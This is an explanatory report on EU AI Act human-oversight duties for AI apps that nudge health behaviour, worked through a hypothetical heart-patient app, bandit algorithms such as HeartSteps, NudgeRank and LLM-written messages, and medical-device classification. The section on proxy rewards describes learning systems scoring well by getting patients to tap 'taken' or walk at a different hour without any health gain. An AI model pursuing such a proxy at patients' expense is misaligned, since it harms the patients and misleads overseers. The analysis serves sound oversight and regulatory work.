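# Human oversight of AI systems that nudge health behaviour: what EU law asks and whether it can be done at scale

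## What persuasive health AI is and what human oversight means

Persuasive health AI means AI systems that select, write or time messages to change people's health behaviour, for example to get them to walk more, take a prescribed tablet, eat differently or stop smoking. The messages mostly arrive on a phone or watch, and often no member of staff has looked at them first. Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight, meaning that people can effectively oversee any AI system that the Act treats as high-risk. It is much less clear how anyone would do this for a system that messages many thousands of patients a day.

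Most such messages are nudges. *Responsible nudging for social good* (Capasso and Umbrello, 2021) uses Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's standard definition of a nudge as a change in how a choice is presented that predictably alters behaviour without removing options or significantly changing costs. A message that a walk would lift your mood is a nudge, but a fine for inactivity or a large discount on health insurance is not. Manipulation is separate from nudging because it works by impairing a person's ability to make an informed decision, and the Act bans certain harmful forms of it.

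Nudges of this kind do not reliably work. *Digital nudging techniques for behaviour change in lifestyle medicine* (Taniar, King and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 52 studies of digital health nudges. The most common type was the one-way nudge, which a person receives without contributing anything, and 23 of the studies used it. Nudges sent as messages had mixed results. Tailored texts helped people cut down on unhealthy snacks, but daily texts with links to exercise videos made almost no difference to remote workers.

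### From a fixed reminder to generated text

The simplest health message is a phone alarm that shows "Take your tablet" at eight every morning. The words never change, and the alarm goes off even if the person has already taken the tablet. Whoever is responsible for it can check it once and know what it will do every day.

Tailoring means fitting the content, tone or timing of a message to one person's data, and hand-written rules can do this. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that enrolled 13,463 users of Fitbit activity trackers in the United States. One group received a daily message chosen by fixed rules. Its members first answered a survey about six possible barriers to exercise, such as poor planning or a lack of company. The software scored each barrier as 5 minus the person's average answer, then picked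 each day's theme at random, with probabilities proportional to the scores. Someone who averaged 2 on planning and 4 on physical ability therefore had barrier scores of 3 and 1, and could expect three messages about planning for every one about ability. The rule stayed the same for 60 days, however the person responded.

A second group in the trial received messages from the same library, but the software learned which messages to send to whom. It compared each person's steps in the 24 hours after a message with their usual walking and used the results to revise its policy, the rule that selects the next message based on what is known about a person. After a month, this group was walking 238 steps a day more than the fixed-rules group and 296 more than people who received no nudges. After two months, it was still 210 steps a day ahead of the people without nudges, but its lead over the fixed-rules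 group was no longer statistically significant. The gains were small, and the volunteers were mostly women. Capasso and Umbrello use Karen Yeung's term "hypernudge" for a nudge that keeps reconfiguring itself from feedback in this way.

The library in that trial held about 155 messages, all written or checked by behavioural scientists. So people had read every sentence the system could send, even though nobody approved individual decisions to send one. This safeguard is lost when the system writes its own text.

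*Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (Hofer, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares fixed messages with personalised ones. For four weeks, 54 people, most of them young adults at a university, received a daily message about physical activity. Some messages were templates written by psychologists, with the same wording for everyone. One template warned that skipping a 30-minute walk raises the risk of weight gain, poor sleep and heart problems. For other messages, a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, adapted the wording to the person's mood, stress and what they had just typed about their day. Participants found the adapted messages clearly more helpful, and the best version averaged 3.89 out of 5. When the model could also choose the persuasive technique, it relied heavily on one of the four available.

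*Fine-tuning Large Language Models in Behavioral Psychology* reports a similar result for the model MHC-Coach. In that study, 632 people compared the model's exercise messages with messages by human experts. When the messages matched the person's readiness to change, 68% preferred the model's. Both studies measured what people liked, and a message people like may not change their behaviour. Still, providers have a commercial reason to choose generated text over templates, and no one can review generated text until the model has produced it.

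The Act's definition of an AI system marks where on this ladder AI begins. The European Commission's *Article 3* text defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs such as content, recommendations or decisions. The eight o'clock alarm falls outside this definition because it infers nothing, and a system that follows hand-written rules is a doubtful case at best. A system that learns its policy or generates its messages clearly fits.

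### The heart-patient app

Suppose a hospital network offers an app to 100,000 heart patients. The app has access to each patient's step count, prescribed medicines, logged doses and anything they type in reply. Twice a day it reaches a decision point, when it chooses whether to send a message and which one. A language model writes each message, which is about either walking or medication. The app encourages and reminds patients but does not change their prescriptions. It can send up to 200,000 messages a day, and each one can be different.

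Hospitals already run smaller, simpler systems like this app. *Patient Engagement in a Virtual Cardiac Rehabilitation Platform* analyses the ERA-Nudge trial, which took place at an urban hospital in the United States. Patients in cardiac rehabilitation, the supervised exercise and education that follows a heart attack or heart surgery, received nudges over 12 weeks, first as app notifications and later as text messages. Atluri, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Characteristics of Tailored Text Messages Associated With Increased Physical Activity*, studied tailored texts sent to a similar group of patients. Haag, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *The Last JITAI?*, explored using language models to issue activity prompts in a prospective cardiac rehabilitation setting. The hypothetical app differs from these systems mainly in its scale and in combining their features.

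The Act defines two of the four roles discussed here, the provider and the deployer. The provider, here a software company, develops the AI system or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer, here the hospital network, uses the system under its own authority. If the network built the app itself and ran it under its own name, it would be both.

The recipient is the person who gets the messages. A patient using the app at home is not a deployer, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use. The overseer is a person assigned to monitor the system and able to intervene, perhaps a cardiac nurse or a pharmacist on the network's staff. Provider and overseer will usually work for different organisations, so the person who has to catch bad messages can rarely rewrite the software.

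### Where the Act asks for oversight

The Act sorts AI systems by risk, which it defines as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels. The highest covers nine banned practices, including harmful manipulation. The next covers high-risk systems, which can seriously endanger health, safety or fundamental rights and which carry strict duties. The other two are limited risk and minimal risk. Most AI applications belong at the bottom. In *Risk levels*, the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives spam filters and customer service chatbots as examples and says that such applications face minimal rules, such as transparency obligations, or none. The duty of human oversight in Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, and many health apps may not fall into that category. The duty is not yet in force. According to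 artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, it applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the category of system.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, offers a working definition of human oversight in which at least one person actively monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. The EDPS calls oversight effective when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm, and warns that adding a human to the process does not ensure better results. Effectiveness is a demanding standard, since a nurse who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can stop it may well not improve outcomes.

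The definition leaves open what role the person plays. In 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, a panel appointed by the European Commission, published ethics guidelines that distinguish three arrangements for human oversight. The guidelines are not binding, but their terms are still used. Human agency and oversight comes first in the Commission's list of the guidelines' seven requirements.

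A single message shows how much the arrangements differ. A woman of 68 had a heart attack eight weeks ago. Her step count has dropped for three days, and she has not logged this morning's tablet. At half past four the app generates: "You managed 20 minutes by the river on Sunday. Could you do that again before dinner, and take your tablet if you missed it this morning?" The message is friendly, but it could be wrong in two ways. She may be walking less because she is short of breath, which after a heart attack needs a doctor's attention rather than more walking. Taking the missed tablet late could also be wrong, depending on the medicine.

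With a **human in the loop**, a person takes part in each decision before it takes effect. The message waits in a queue until a nurse approves, edits or blocks it. A nurse with the record open might see that the patient rang on Friday about her breathing, and might phone her instead of sending the message. This depends on the nurse having the record, the time to read it and a reason to doubt a message that looks fine. The expert group said that intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases neither possible nor desirable.

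With a **human on the loop**, the message goes out at half past four without anyone approving it. An overseer monitors how many messages mention missed doses, how many patients reply with symptoms, and what patients complain about. If something looks wrong, the overseer can switch off missed-dose messages for everyone or halt the app. This protects later patients better than the one who received the message. Unlike a wrong entry in a hospital record, a message can't be reversed once the patient has read it, and she has probably acted on it by the time a pattern shows up.

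With a **human in command**, people decide whether, where and within what limits the system is used. The network's senior doctors might rule before launch that the app must never advise on missed doses, or that three days of falling step counts should lead to a phone call instead of a message. Under either rule the app would not have sent this text, but nobody would have looked at her case, and the rules would not catch a danger the doctors had not thought of.

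A hospital can combine all three, and the boundaries between them are not sharp. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, instead distinguishes overseers who can change a decision before the system issues it, like the nurse at the queue, from those who can only correct it afterwards, like someone who reads the logs the next morning. But Laux points out that people who build a fully automated system also shape its decisions, for example by setting a threshold. The doctors who wrote the rule about falling step counts affected the woman's message just as a nurse editing it would have, even though they never saw her name.

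"Human in the loop" is one form of human oversight, but many people, even standards bodies, use the term to mean human oversight in general. Laux quotes an international technical report under which high-risk systems must have "a qualified human in the loop" to authorise automated decisions. The European Commission's *Article 14* text requires that natural persons can effectively oversee the system while it is in use, through measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", and does not contain that phrase. The EDPS (2026) takes a similar view of oversight of automated decisions, in a checklist that accepts lighter approaches where the risk is lower.

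The confusion can do harm. Laux cites research in which people at first trusted an AI system more when they heard that a human was in the loop. If the 100,000 heart patients hear that "our staff oversee this app", many will picture a nurse reading their messages, though the statement would also be true if the staff were one pharmacist with a dashboard.

The two questions for the heart-patient app are which of these arrangements the law requires, if it covers the app at all, and which a hospital network can make work at 200,000 messages a day. The law might require a kind of attention that no hospital could staff, or it might accept an arrangement that is easy to run but would not have helped the woman with the falling step count.

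## How an automated system chooses and times its messages

Researchers call software that picks the moment for a health prompt a just-in-time adaptive intervention. *Missing data in microrandomized trials* divides such systems into six parts and illustrates them with a trial of prompts for people giving up smoking. The middle column below comes from that paper, and the right-hand column applies the same parts to the heart-patient app.

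| Part | Smoking trial | Heart-patient app |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term outcome | Seven days in a row without smoking by week 12 | Fewer repeat heart attacks |
| Near-term outcome | Use of a self-control technique in the past hour | Steps in the next 30 minutes; doses logged |
| Decision points | Every two hours while awake | Twice a day |
| Tailoring variables | Self-reported stress | Steps, prescriptions, logged doses, typed replies |
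| Message options | An easy technique, a more demanding one, or nothing | A message about walking, one about medication, or nothing |
| Decision rule | If-then statements that link stress to an option | A policy that the software learns |

Designers build the system to improve the long-term outcome, but that outcome is known far too late to guide the next message. The software therefore chooses messages to improve the near-term outcome, which the designers expect to lead to the long-term one.

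The systematic review *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for Behavior Change in Physiological Health Outcomes* found 11 studies with a decision point every minute and another 11 with between one and several a day. A system that checks every minute makes 1,440 decisions a day about each person, and nearly all of them are decisions not to send a message. Those decisions can also be mistakes, but they leave no message for a reviewer to read.

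Tailoring variables can be anything from the weather to a person's heart rate, according to *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)*. In practice they are mostly what a device can measure. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions to Reduce Sedentary Behavior and Promote Physical Activity* covers 12 systems for patients with chronic disease. Most of the studies took their data from wearables and phone sensors, and only four added people's own reports. For the 68-year-old woman whose step count fell for three days, this means her watch records that she is walking less but not that she is short of breath.

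### One decision for one patient

Designers can write the decision rule by hand or let the software learn it. A common learning method is the contextual bandit, named after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine. A gambler facing a row of machines must choose between trying unfamiliar ones and playing the best one found so far. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, describe the same trade-off between exploration, which gathers information, and exploitation, which uses it. "Contextual" means that the best choice can depend on the situation.

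At each decision point, the software observes a state, which is what it has recorded about the person and the moment. It then takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well things went. A plain bandit algorithm aims for the highest immediate reward and ignores later effects.

HeartSteps, an American walking app, is a well-documented example. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes the version for people with mildly raised blood pressure, which decides five times a day whether to suggest a walk. The state includes the person's location, the temperature, recent step counts and how much they use the app. The two actions are sending a suggestion and sending nothing. The reward is the logarithm of the number of steps in the next 30 minutes, so an increase from 100 steps to 200 counts as much as one from 1,000 to 2,000.

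The designers added a correction for annoyance, because a bandit algorithm that optimises only for the next half hour will send too many messages. The app keeps a running "dosage" score. At each decision point it multiplies the old score by 0.95 and adds 1 if the person has received a suggestion since the previous decision point. With five decision points a day, a suggestion keeps about 77% of its weight after a day and 17% after a week. The algorithm uses this score to estimate how much another message would reduce future walking.

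It then works out the probability of sending:

*Probability of sending = the chance that the message's effect exceeds its burden, kept between 10% and 80%*

The algorithm sets the probability of each action based on its current estimate of the effect and how uncertain that estimate is, a method called Thompson sampling. When the evidence is weak, the probability stays near the middle of its range, so the algorithm tries both actions and learns from each.

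Suppose the heart-patient app uses the same method for its walking messages, with these invented numbers. At half past four, the app estimates that a message would raise the woman's log steps by 0.20 (about 22% more steps), with a standard deviation of 0.25. The burden is 0.10, so a message is worth sending only if it raises her steps by more than about 10%. The estimate is 0.10 above that threshold, or 0.4 standard deviations, and a normal distribution gives a 66% chance that the true effect is above it. This is within the limits, so the app decides at random whether to send the message, with a 66% probability of sending it.

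Say it sends the message. At this time of day she would usually take 150 steps in half an hour, but she takes only 60. The observed effect is the logarithm of 60/150, which is −0.92. One half hour proves little, because step counts jump about for all sorts of reasons. If the standard deviation of that noise is 1, the new observation gets a weight of 1 and the earlier estimate a weight of 1/0.25², or 16:

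*New estimate = (16 × 0.20 + 1 × (−0.92)) / 17 = 0.13*

The standard deviation shrinks slightly, to 0.24. The message has also raised the burden, say to 0.12. At the next decision point, the following morning, the estimated effect is barely above the burden, and the probability of sending drops from 66% to 52%. Had she walked 400 steps, it would have risen to 70%. (The real algorithm is more complicated, since it estimates the person's usual steps at the same time and lets the effect vary with the situation.)

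The calculation has worked as intended: the app has recorded her 60 steps as a weak response to a message and will now message her slightly less often. It doesn't take into account why she stopped, even if she couldn't get her breath. To estimate whether a suggestion will help, HeartSteps uses how much the person's steps around that time of day have varied over the past week, but not their steps in the previous half hour. Its designers found that the half-hour count predicted later steps well but didn't predict the effect of a suggestion, so HeartSteps uses that count only to forecast how much the person would walk without one.

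The app also corrects itself slowly. If every message met the same poor response, ten messages would bring the calculated probability down to about 4%. Sending those ten would take nearly four weeks, because the app would send less often as the probability fell. The lower limit would then hold the probability of sending at 10%, or one message every five days on average, for as long as the app ran.

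Something similar happened in the HeartSteps pilot. One participant walked less after the suggestions began, and the estimated effect fell below zero. The probability of sending a suggestion still ranged between 20% and 40%, which Liao and colleagues judged was probably too high. Another participant responded well at first, then began to lose interest around 10 July, but the probability didn't start to fall until 16 July. The team caught the problem when they reviewed these records and began revising the algorithm, but this was too late to help those two participants.

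Before launch, an overseer can know the limits on the probability of sending a message, the list of variables and the reward, because the designers set them. The designers can also forbid messages in some situations. HeartSteps, for example, sends nothing when its sensors suggest that the person is driving. If people have written the messages, the overseer can read those too. Nobody can know in advance what policy the system will have for a given patient after six weeks, because it depends on how she responds. Even an overseer who knew the policy could state only the probability that a message will go out on a particular afternoon.

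HeartSteps learns separately for each person. Other systems pool data across people, which speeds up learning but, as Gazi and colleagues note, risks pulling everyone towards the average. With pooling, one patient's response can also change the messages another patient gets.

### Ranking messages for a whole population

NudgeRank ranks health messages for each user, as a streaming service's recommender system ranks films for each viewer. The company CueZen built it for Singapore's Health Promotion Board, and since July 2023 it has produced daily nudges for over 1.1 million users of the board's Healthy 365 app. *NudgeRank* (Chiam, Lim and Teredesai, 2024) describes how the system works.

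Staff first write a library of message templates and say who each one is for, such as inactive young adults. These targeting rules give every user a list of candidate messages. The system then maps the connections between users, messages and more than 130 facts about users, such as age group or weekly steps. A neural network uses this map to predict which messages each person is likely to open or rate as useful, based partly on what similar people did, and ranks the candidates accordingly.

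The system then filters the messages. In Singapore, the filters allowed one nudge a day and removed any that the person had received or rated "not useful" in the past week. To keep learning, the system replaces 30% of the chosen messages with random ones from the person's candidate list. The paper describes this step as coming after the filters, and it isn't clear whether the random messages must pass them too. Finally, the software fills in personal details, such as last week's average steps.

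This design makes the content highly predictable. In a 12-week trial of the platform, the board's experts wrote all 96 nudges, and one person could read the whole library in an afternoon. The targeting rules and daily limit are equally easy to check. It is much harder to predict who will get which message tomorrow, since the network retrains every day on new data and some choices are random. A template that is harmless for most people can also be wrong for one. "Skip the lift and take the stairs" is good advice for most office workers but perhaps not for someone who had a heart attack eight weeks ago. The overseer would have to make sure the targeting rules keep that template from such a person.

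### Messages that a language model writes

A language model can write the messages and sometimes also assess the person receiving them. *Designing Adaptive Digital Nudging Systems with LLM-Driven Reasoning* (Santilli, Alipour and Moghaddam, 2026) presents a design in which it does both. The system collects signals such as clicks and hesitation times, and a language model uses them to judge how attentive the user is, how ready they are to change, and whether they are thinking quickly or carefully. The software then selects one of many persuasive strategies and generates a message to fit. A separate module checks every message against ethical and legal rules before it reaches the user.

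The team tried the design with 15 people for home energy saving, so it remains unproven in health. The team also asked 13 software architects to assess it. One liked having the ethics check outside the message generator, where people can test and audit it. Another worried that a supplier's update might make the model classify users differently, and asked, "How do you regression test that?" Regression testing means rerunning old checks after a change to make sure nothing has broken. It works best when the same input always gives the same output, which is often not the case with language models.

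For the heart-patient app, the provider could fix the model's instructions, the permitted topics and the times of day before launch. It could also generate thousands of sample messages for clinicians to read. The message a patient gets will still be new, so clinicians will not have read it before launch. New messages also make learning harder, because a bandit needs results from many uses of the same option. If no two messages are alike, it can learn only about broad categories, such as "encouragement" or "reminder", and a category can have a good average result even if it includes a bad message.

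### Do the messages work, and does tailoring help?

Much of the large-scale evidence comes from trials that compare tailored messages with no messages. These trials can't show that the tailoring had any effect, since a plain reminder might have worked just as well.

*Co-Pilot for Health* (Chiam, Lim and colleagues, 2024) reports the biggest trial, which compared 84,764 people in Singapore who got a daily nudge for 12 weeks with 84,903 similar people who didn't. Both groups kept receiving the board's mass marketing. The nudged group averaged 3,829 steps a day, 2.2% more than the other group's 3,747, and did 2.7% more minutes of moderate to vigorous exercise a week. The better-known figures, 6.17% more steps and 7.61% more exercise, come from the 7,436 nudged people who were enrolled only in the board's exercise programme. The *NudgeRank* paper gives these figures as though they applied to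 all 84,764.

Even the 2.2% figure needs careful reading, because nudged participants walked about 250 fewer steps a day in week 12 than in the week before the trial, while the comparison group's steps fell by about 330. The nudges may therefore have slowed a decline, which is useful, but "increased daily steps" suggests a rise. The app also received step data only when people opened it, and one of the nudges asked people to sync their trackers. If nudges led more people to open the app, recorded steps could rise without anyone walking further. Most of the authors work for CueZen or hold shares in it.

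The trial also found that people who opened three or more nudges walked 4,445 steps a day, compared with 2,491 for those who opened none. Keen walkers probably open a walking app more often anyway, so this difference may not mean that opening more nudges made people walk more. Nearly two thirds of the nudged group opened no nudges in 12 weeks.

The evidence for the mammography emails is even weaker. *Feasibility of a Reinforcement Learning–Enabled Digital Health Intervention to Promote Mammograms* (Bucher, Blazek and West, 2022) reports on 139,164 women in the American Midwest who were overdue for breast screening. Software assembled each email from parts addressing barriers such as cost or fear of a diagnosis, with 468 possible combinations. It learned from whether women opened emails, clicked, booked and attended. Over nearly two years, 22% of the women attended a mammogram and 10.5% unsubscribed.

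The study had no control group, so nobody knows how many of those women would have gone anyway. The emails began in August 2020, when screening was recovering from its collapse early in the pandemic and many women had a postponed appointment to make up. The three authors worked for Lirio, the company behind the emails. The study shows that a health system can run such a programme at scale, but it can't show that the emails caused any of the 30,637 attendances, let alone that learning made the emails more effective.

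Testing whether tailoring helps requires a comparison group that gets similar messages without it. *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* (Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, 2024) reports such a trial among people with diabetes and symptoms of depression. For 24 weeks, one group got daily texts chosen by a bandit algorithm, another got texts picked at random from the same library, and a control group got only a weekly question about mood. Daily steps rose by 19% in the bandit group, 1.6% in the random group and 3.9% in the control group.

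This is the most encouraging result for tailoring, but it is not clear-cut. By the trial's estimates, the bandit group started at 3,197 steps a day and the random group at 3,698. Adding each group's gain gives almost equal final counts of about 3,800 and 3,760. The bandit group also went without a motivational text on only 9% of occasions, compared with 24% for the random group, so some of the benefit could come from getting more messages. The analysis covered 168 people instead of the planned 276.

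*Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* (Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger trial by some of the same researchers, which found no benefit. It used the same three-way design to test daily tips for coping with low mood and anxiety in 1,121 adults. Depression scores fell by about a quarter over 60 days across the trial, with no significant difference between the groups, including the one that got no tips. Without that control group, the fall could have been mistaken for an effect of the tips. An analysis done afterwards suggested that people with milder symptoms benefited from the algorithm, but a new trial would be needed to confirm this. The researchers also had to remove 97 people from the tailored group because a coding error had kept them from getting the messages the algorithm was meant to choose.

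The Fitbit trial by Lee and colleagues falls somewhere in between, since its algorithm's early lead over fixed rules didn't clearly last. A bandit algorithm sends messages partly at random, so the messages one person receives may also look tailored by chance. *Did we personalize?* (2023) uses resampling to distinguish such chance patterns from real personalization.

There is even less evidence for language models. Silacci, Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for promoting physical activity*, reviewed 13 studies and found good engagement but limited evidence of a lasting effect on device-measured activity. In a 2025 pilot with 36 participants by Oh and colleagues, summarised in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Shaping the Doctor–Patient Relationship*, patients with an AI chatbot were more active than a control group. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility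 of a teacher-supervised ChatGPT-assisted workflow for individualized exercise planning*, ran a six-week pilot in which a coin toss decided which of two university classes would use the AI-assisted plans. With only one class in each group, any existing difference between the classes could look like an effect of the AI.

Research on children has the same gap. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Enabled Physical Activity Intervention Strategies for Children and Adolescents*, found seven studies of AI exercise programmes, two of them using generative AI, and couldn't tell whether any worked better than a comparable programme without AI. Larger trials are planned, including a randomised trial of a digital exercise assistant for adults, described by Vandelanotte, Trost and colleagues (2025) in *MoveMentor*.

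On this evidence, daily messages probably increase walking slightly, at least for a few months. It is uncertain whether tailoring the messages adds much, and unknown whether generated text adds anything. A hospital network considering the heart-patient app has reason to be wary of the argument that a simpler, more reviewable system would deprive patients of a large health benefit, because nobody has shown that a more complex system provides one.

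### When the reward is not health

A learning system improves whatever its reward measures. The hospital network wants fewer heart attacks, but these are rare and come months or years after a message, so the designers choose a proxy, a quicker measure that stands in for the real goal. This proxy is a problem when a message can improve it without improving health.

Clicks and opens are the easiest proxies to collect. Chiam and colleagues tuned NudgeRank to predict which nudges people would open or rate, reasoning that behaviour change begins with reading the message. In the Singapore trial, people opened 19.3% of the nudges about vigorous exercise and 8.7% of those about steps. Yet the gains in exercise and steps were similar in size, and the gain in exercise was less consistent from week to week. A system that learned only from opens would favour the exercise nudges even though their higher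 open rate did not come with a larger gain.

In the mammography study, 34,780 women booked an appointment but only 15,636 ever clicked on the link in an email, so at least 19,000 booked without clicking, by phone or through the hospital's website. Women in their seventies clicked a little over half as often as women in their fifties, but their attendance was only about a fifth lower. Software that learned only from clicks would have learned mostly from younger women. Bucher and colleagues avoided the worst of this problem by having the system learn from bookings and attendance too, which was possible because a mammogram is a single event that the hospital records.

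Walking and medication offer no such event. Steps in the next half hour are a closer measure of health than clicks, but the app also earns a reward when a patient takes her evening walk at five instead of seven and walks no further than usual. Liao and colleagues note that wristbands also count stray hand movements. For medication, the app records only that a patient logged a dose, so a reminder would score very well if it got people to tap "taken" just to stop the messages, whether or not they had swallowed the tablet.

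Mood is a difficult target too. The algorithm in the trial of coping tips was designed to raise people's daily mood ratings, but the researchers judged success by questionnaires on depression and anxiety, and the tailored group did no better on those. Daily mood ratings may be a poor proxy for depression and anxiety, or the tips may have been too weak for it to matter which ones people received, and the results are consistent with either explanation.

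Designers can choose better proxies. Gazi and colleagues describe methods that build a reward from several short-term measures with a known link to the long-term outcome, or that combine early and late outcomes. The HeartSteps team has changed its reward between trials, after studying the data. A later version added an estimate of future benefit to the half-hour step count, and an early plan for the fifth version uses the person's daily commitment to being active. The algorithm couldn't have made these changes itself, because it cannot detect that its reward is the wrong one.

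Even an accurate step count is a poor measure of whether a message was good for the woman who is short of breath. A message that persuades her to walk anyway earns a high reward, which makes the app more likely to send her another. An overseer whose dashboard showed only average steps would count that message as a success.

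## Which health systems must have human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which Article 6 defines in two ways. A system is high-risk if it is a product under certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product before sale. It is also high-risk if its intended use appears in Annex III, a closed list that includes recruitment, credit scoring and some uses of biometric data. Neither Article 6 nor Annex III mentions nudging, so the same prompt to take a walk can require oversight under Article 14 in one product but not in another.

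The most detailed reading of Article 6 so far is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May and open for consultation until 23 July. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, but there was no sign of an adopted text in early December. The final version won't be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the authorities that enforce the Act will probably still use it as their starting point.

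Classification depends on a system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Providers classify their own systems, but the authorities can correct the classification and fine a provider that misclassifies a system to avoid the rules. The European Commission warns that a provider can't avoid a high-risk classification by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service while its marketing promotes them.

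### When a nudge is a medical device

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) is the most important safety law for health apps. It covers products with a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. *Reaching the last mile?* (Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a wooden stick, which is a food accessory in an ice lolly but a medical device if the manufacturer sells it for holding down a patient's tongue.

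One paper analyses a chatbot for stroke survivors. Two researchers in human–computer interaction listed the choices a designer faces and assessed how each option would affect the chatbot's legal status. Four legal scholars then reviewed the assessments, and the group repeated this process three times until everyone agreed. Their conclusions are informed opinion, so a regulator could judge a particular product differently.

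Once software counts as a medical device, its risk class usually depends on Rule 11 of the MDR, which Marsfeldt and colleagues summarise as follows:

| Class | What the software does | Check before sale |
|---|---|---|
| I | Has a medical purpose but meets none of the conditions below | The provider certifies it |
| IIa | Informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, or monitors physiological processes | A notified body reviews documents |
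| IIb | As IIa, but an error could cause serious deterioration or lead to surgery, or a monitoring error could pose immediate danger | A notified body reviews more and carries out audits |
| III | Informs decisions where an error could cause death or irreversible deterioration | A notified body carries out a full review and audits |

The outside assessment that Article 6 refers to is a review by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks medical devices. AI systems that are medical devices of Class IIa or above need this review, so they are high-risk. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, says this covers the vast majority of medical devices that use AI.

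A small change can turn a wellness product into a medical device. "Taking a daily walk can improve overall well-being" is ordinary advice in an app for the general public. Marsfeldt and colleagues think the same sentence may count as therapy in an app for stroke survivors that presents walking as a way to recover movement. A chatbot that patients receive at hospital discharge as part of their follow-up care is probably a medical device too, even if it gives only general information.

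If the setting doesn't determine whether a system must have human oversight, its design can, including the role the software plays. An assistant passes on stored facts, an educator explains them, a coach encourages healthy behaviour and a clinical expert applies medical knowledge to one patient's case. A coach that gives only general advice can stay outside the MDR, while a clinical expert is generally in Class IIa or above. Regulators look mainly at what the software is meant to do, so calling it an "AI doctor" doesn't by itself make it a clinical expert. If it has several roles, they typically assess it on the riskiest one.

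Actionability, or how directly a message guides what the patient does, also matters. Suppose a patient asks whether to take a blood thinner in the morning. A chatbot that quotes the time listed in the medical record is passing on information, but one that replies "No, you are supposed to take that at noon" is using the same data to correct the patient's treatment.

Proactivity concerns what prompts the software to give unrequested advice. Such advice is likely to bring an app under the MDR if it is based on a known illness or on a prediction from someone's behaviour or health data, but a daily tip that is the same for everyone is unlikely to do so. Unrequested advice alone doesn't make an app a medical device, but it can decide a borderline case.

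On all these points the heart-patient app looks medical. Patients get it from their hospital, and it uses their health data to advise on walking and missed tablets. The tablet advice is the more medical part, and it affects the classification of the whole app because regulators go by the riskiest intended use. The app is almost certainly a medical device, probably of at least Class IIa. Class IIb is possible, since wrong advice about a heart medicine could do serious harm.

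The network could drop the medication messages and send only general encouragement to walk. The app would still be a medical device because of who receives it and why, but Marsfeldt and colleagues consider Class I defensible for functions that don't influence diagnosis, monitoring or treatment. The provider might struggle to show that the walking messages don't influence treatment, since exercise is itself part of treatment after a heart attack.

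### Whether Class I software can be high-risk

The provider of a Class I app certifies it without a notified body, and law firms disagree about whether this can keep the app out of the high-risk category. Taylor Wessing thinks that certain Class I devices may fall outside it. Osborne Clarke, in *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), argues that a provider can't use self-certification to avoid the category.

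The disagreement is about a passage in the draft guidelines on products whose manufacturers can choose how to prove that the products comply. Makers of some toys, for example, may skip the outside check if they apply official technical standards. The European Commission says this choice doesn't affect whether the AI in the toy is high-risk, because the law still subjects the toy to stricter scrutiny.

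A close reading of the draft supports Taylor Wessing. The Commission treats Article 6(1) as setting two conditions that must both hold, and one is that product law requires an outside assessment. It accepts self-checking as equivalent only where the manufacturer must apply official standards to be allowed to self-check. Osborne Clarke itself points out that the MDR sets no such condition for Class I. The provider of a Class I app has therefore not opted out of an outside assessment, because the MDR never required one. The exceptions are sterile devices and those with a measuring function, which need a notified body. Marsfeldt and colleagues also generally place Class I chatbots in the limited-risk tier.

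Ordinary Class I software is probably not high-risk as a medical device. This is an inference, since the Commission's draft chapter on regulated products doesn't mention Class I, and the final guidelines or a court could contradict it. If it is right, Article 14 applies to medical nudging software from Class IIa upward, and providers have a strong incentive to stay below that class.

### When a wearable reads the heart

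A product with no medical purpose can still be high-risk under Annex III. For wearables, the relevant area is biometrics, which includes AI systems that infer a sensitive characteristic, such as health, from biometric data and sort people by it.

The AI Act defines biometric data more broadly than EU data protection law, which limits the term to data that can identify a particular person. The European Commission counts gait, heartbeats and electrocardiograms (ECGs) as biometric data under the Act. One of its examples of a high-risk system records how patients walk, infers signs of disease and assigns each patient to a group, such as early or advanced stage. Osborne Clarke advises companies to check whether the same reasoning applies to their tools if they sort patients by risk of chronic disease.

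A watch fits this description if it infers from heart rhythm that its wearer has a high risk of heart disease, then sends the messages meant for that group. An app that takes the same risk label from a questionnaire or hospital record doesn't fit, because it hasn't inferred the label from biometric data. Using biometric data to infer age or gender is also outside this entry, because the law doesn't treat either as a sensitive characteristic.

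Many nudging apps are harder to classify. HeartSteps and NudgeRank rely heavily on step counts. The Commission counts gait analysis as biometric, but a step count reveals little about how someone walks, and the Commission's examples of biometric sorting don't include step counts. It also isn't always clear whether a category concerns health. "At risk of heart failure" does, but "inactive this week" could be a health category or just a description of behaviour.

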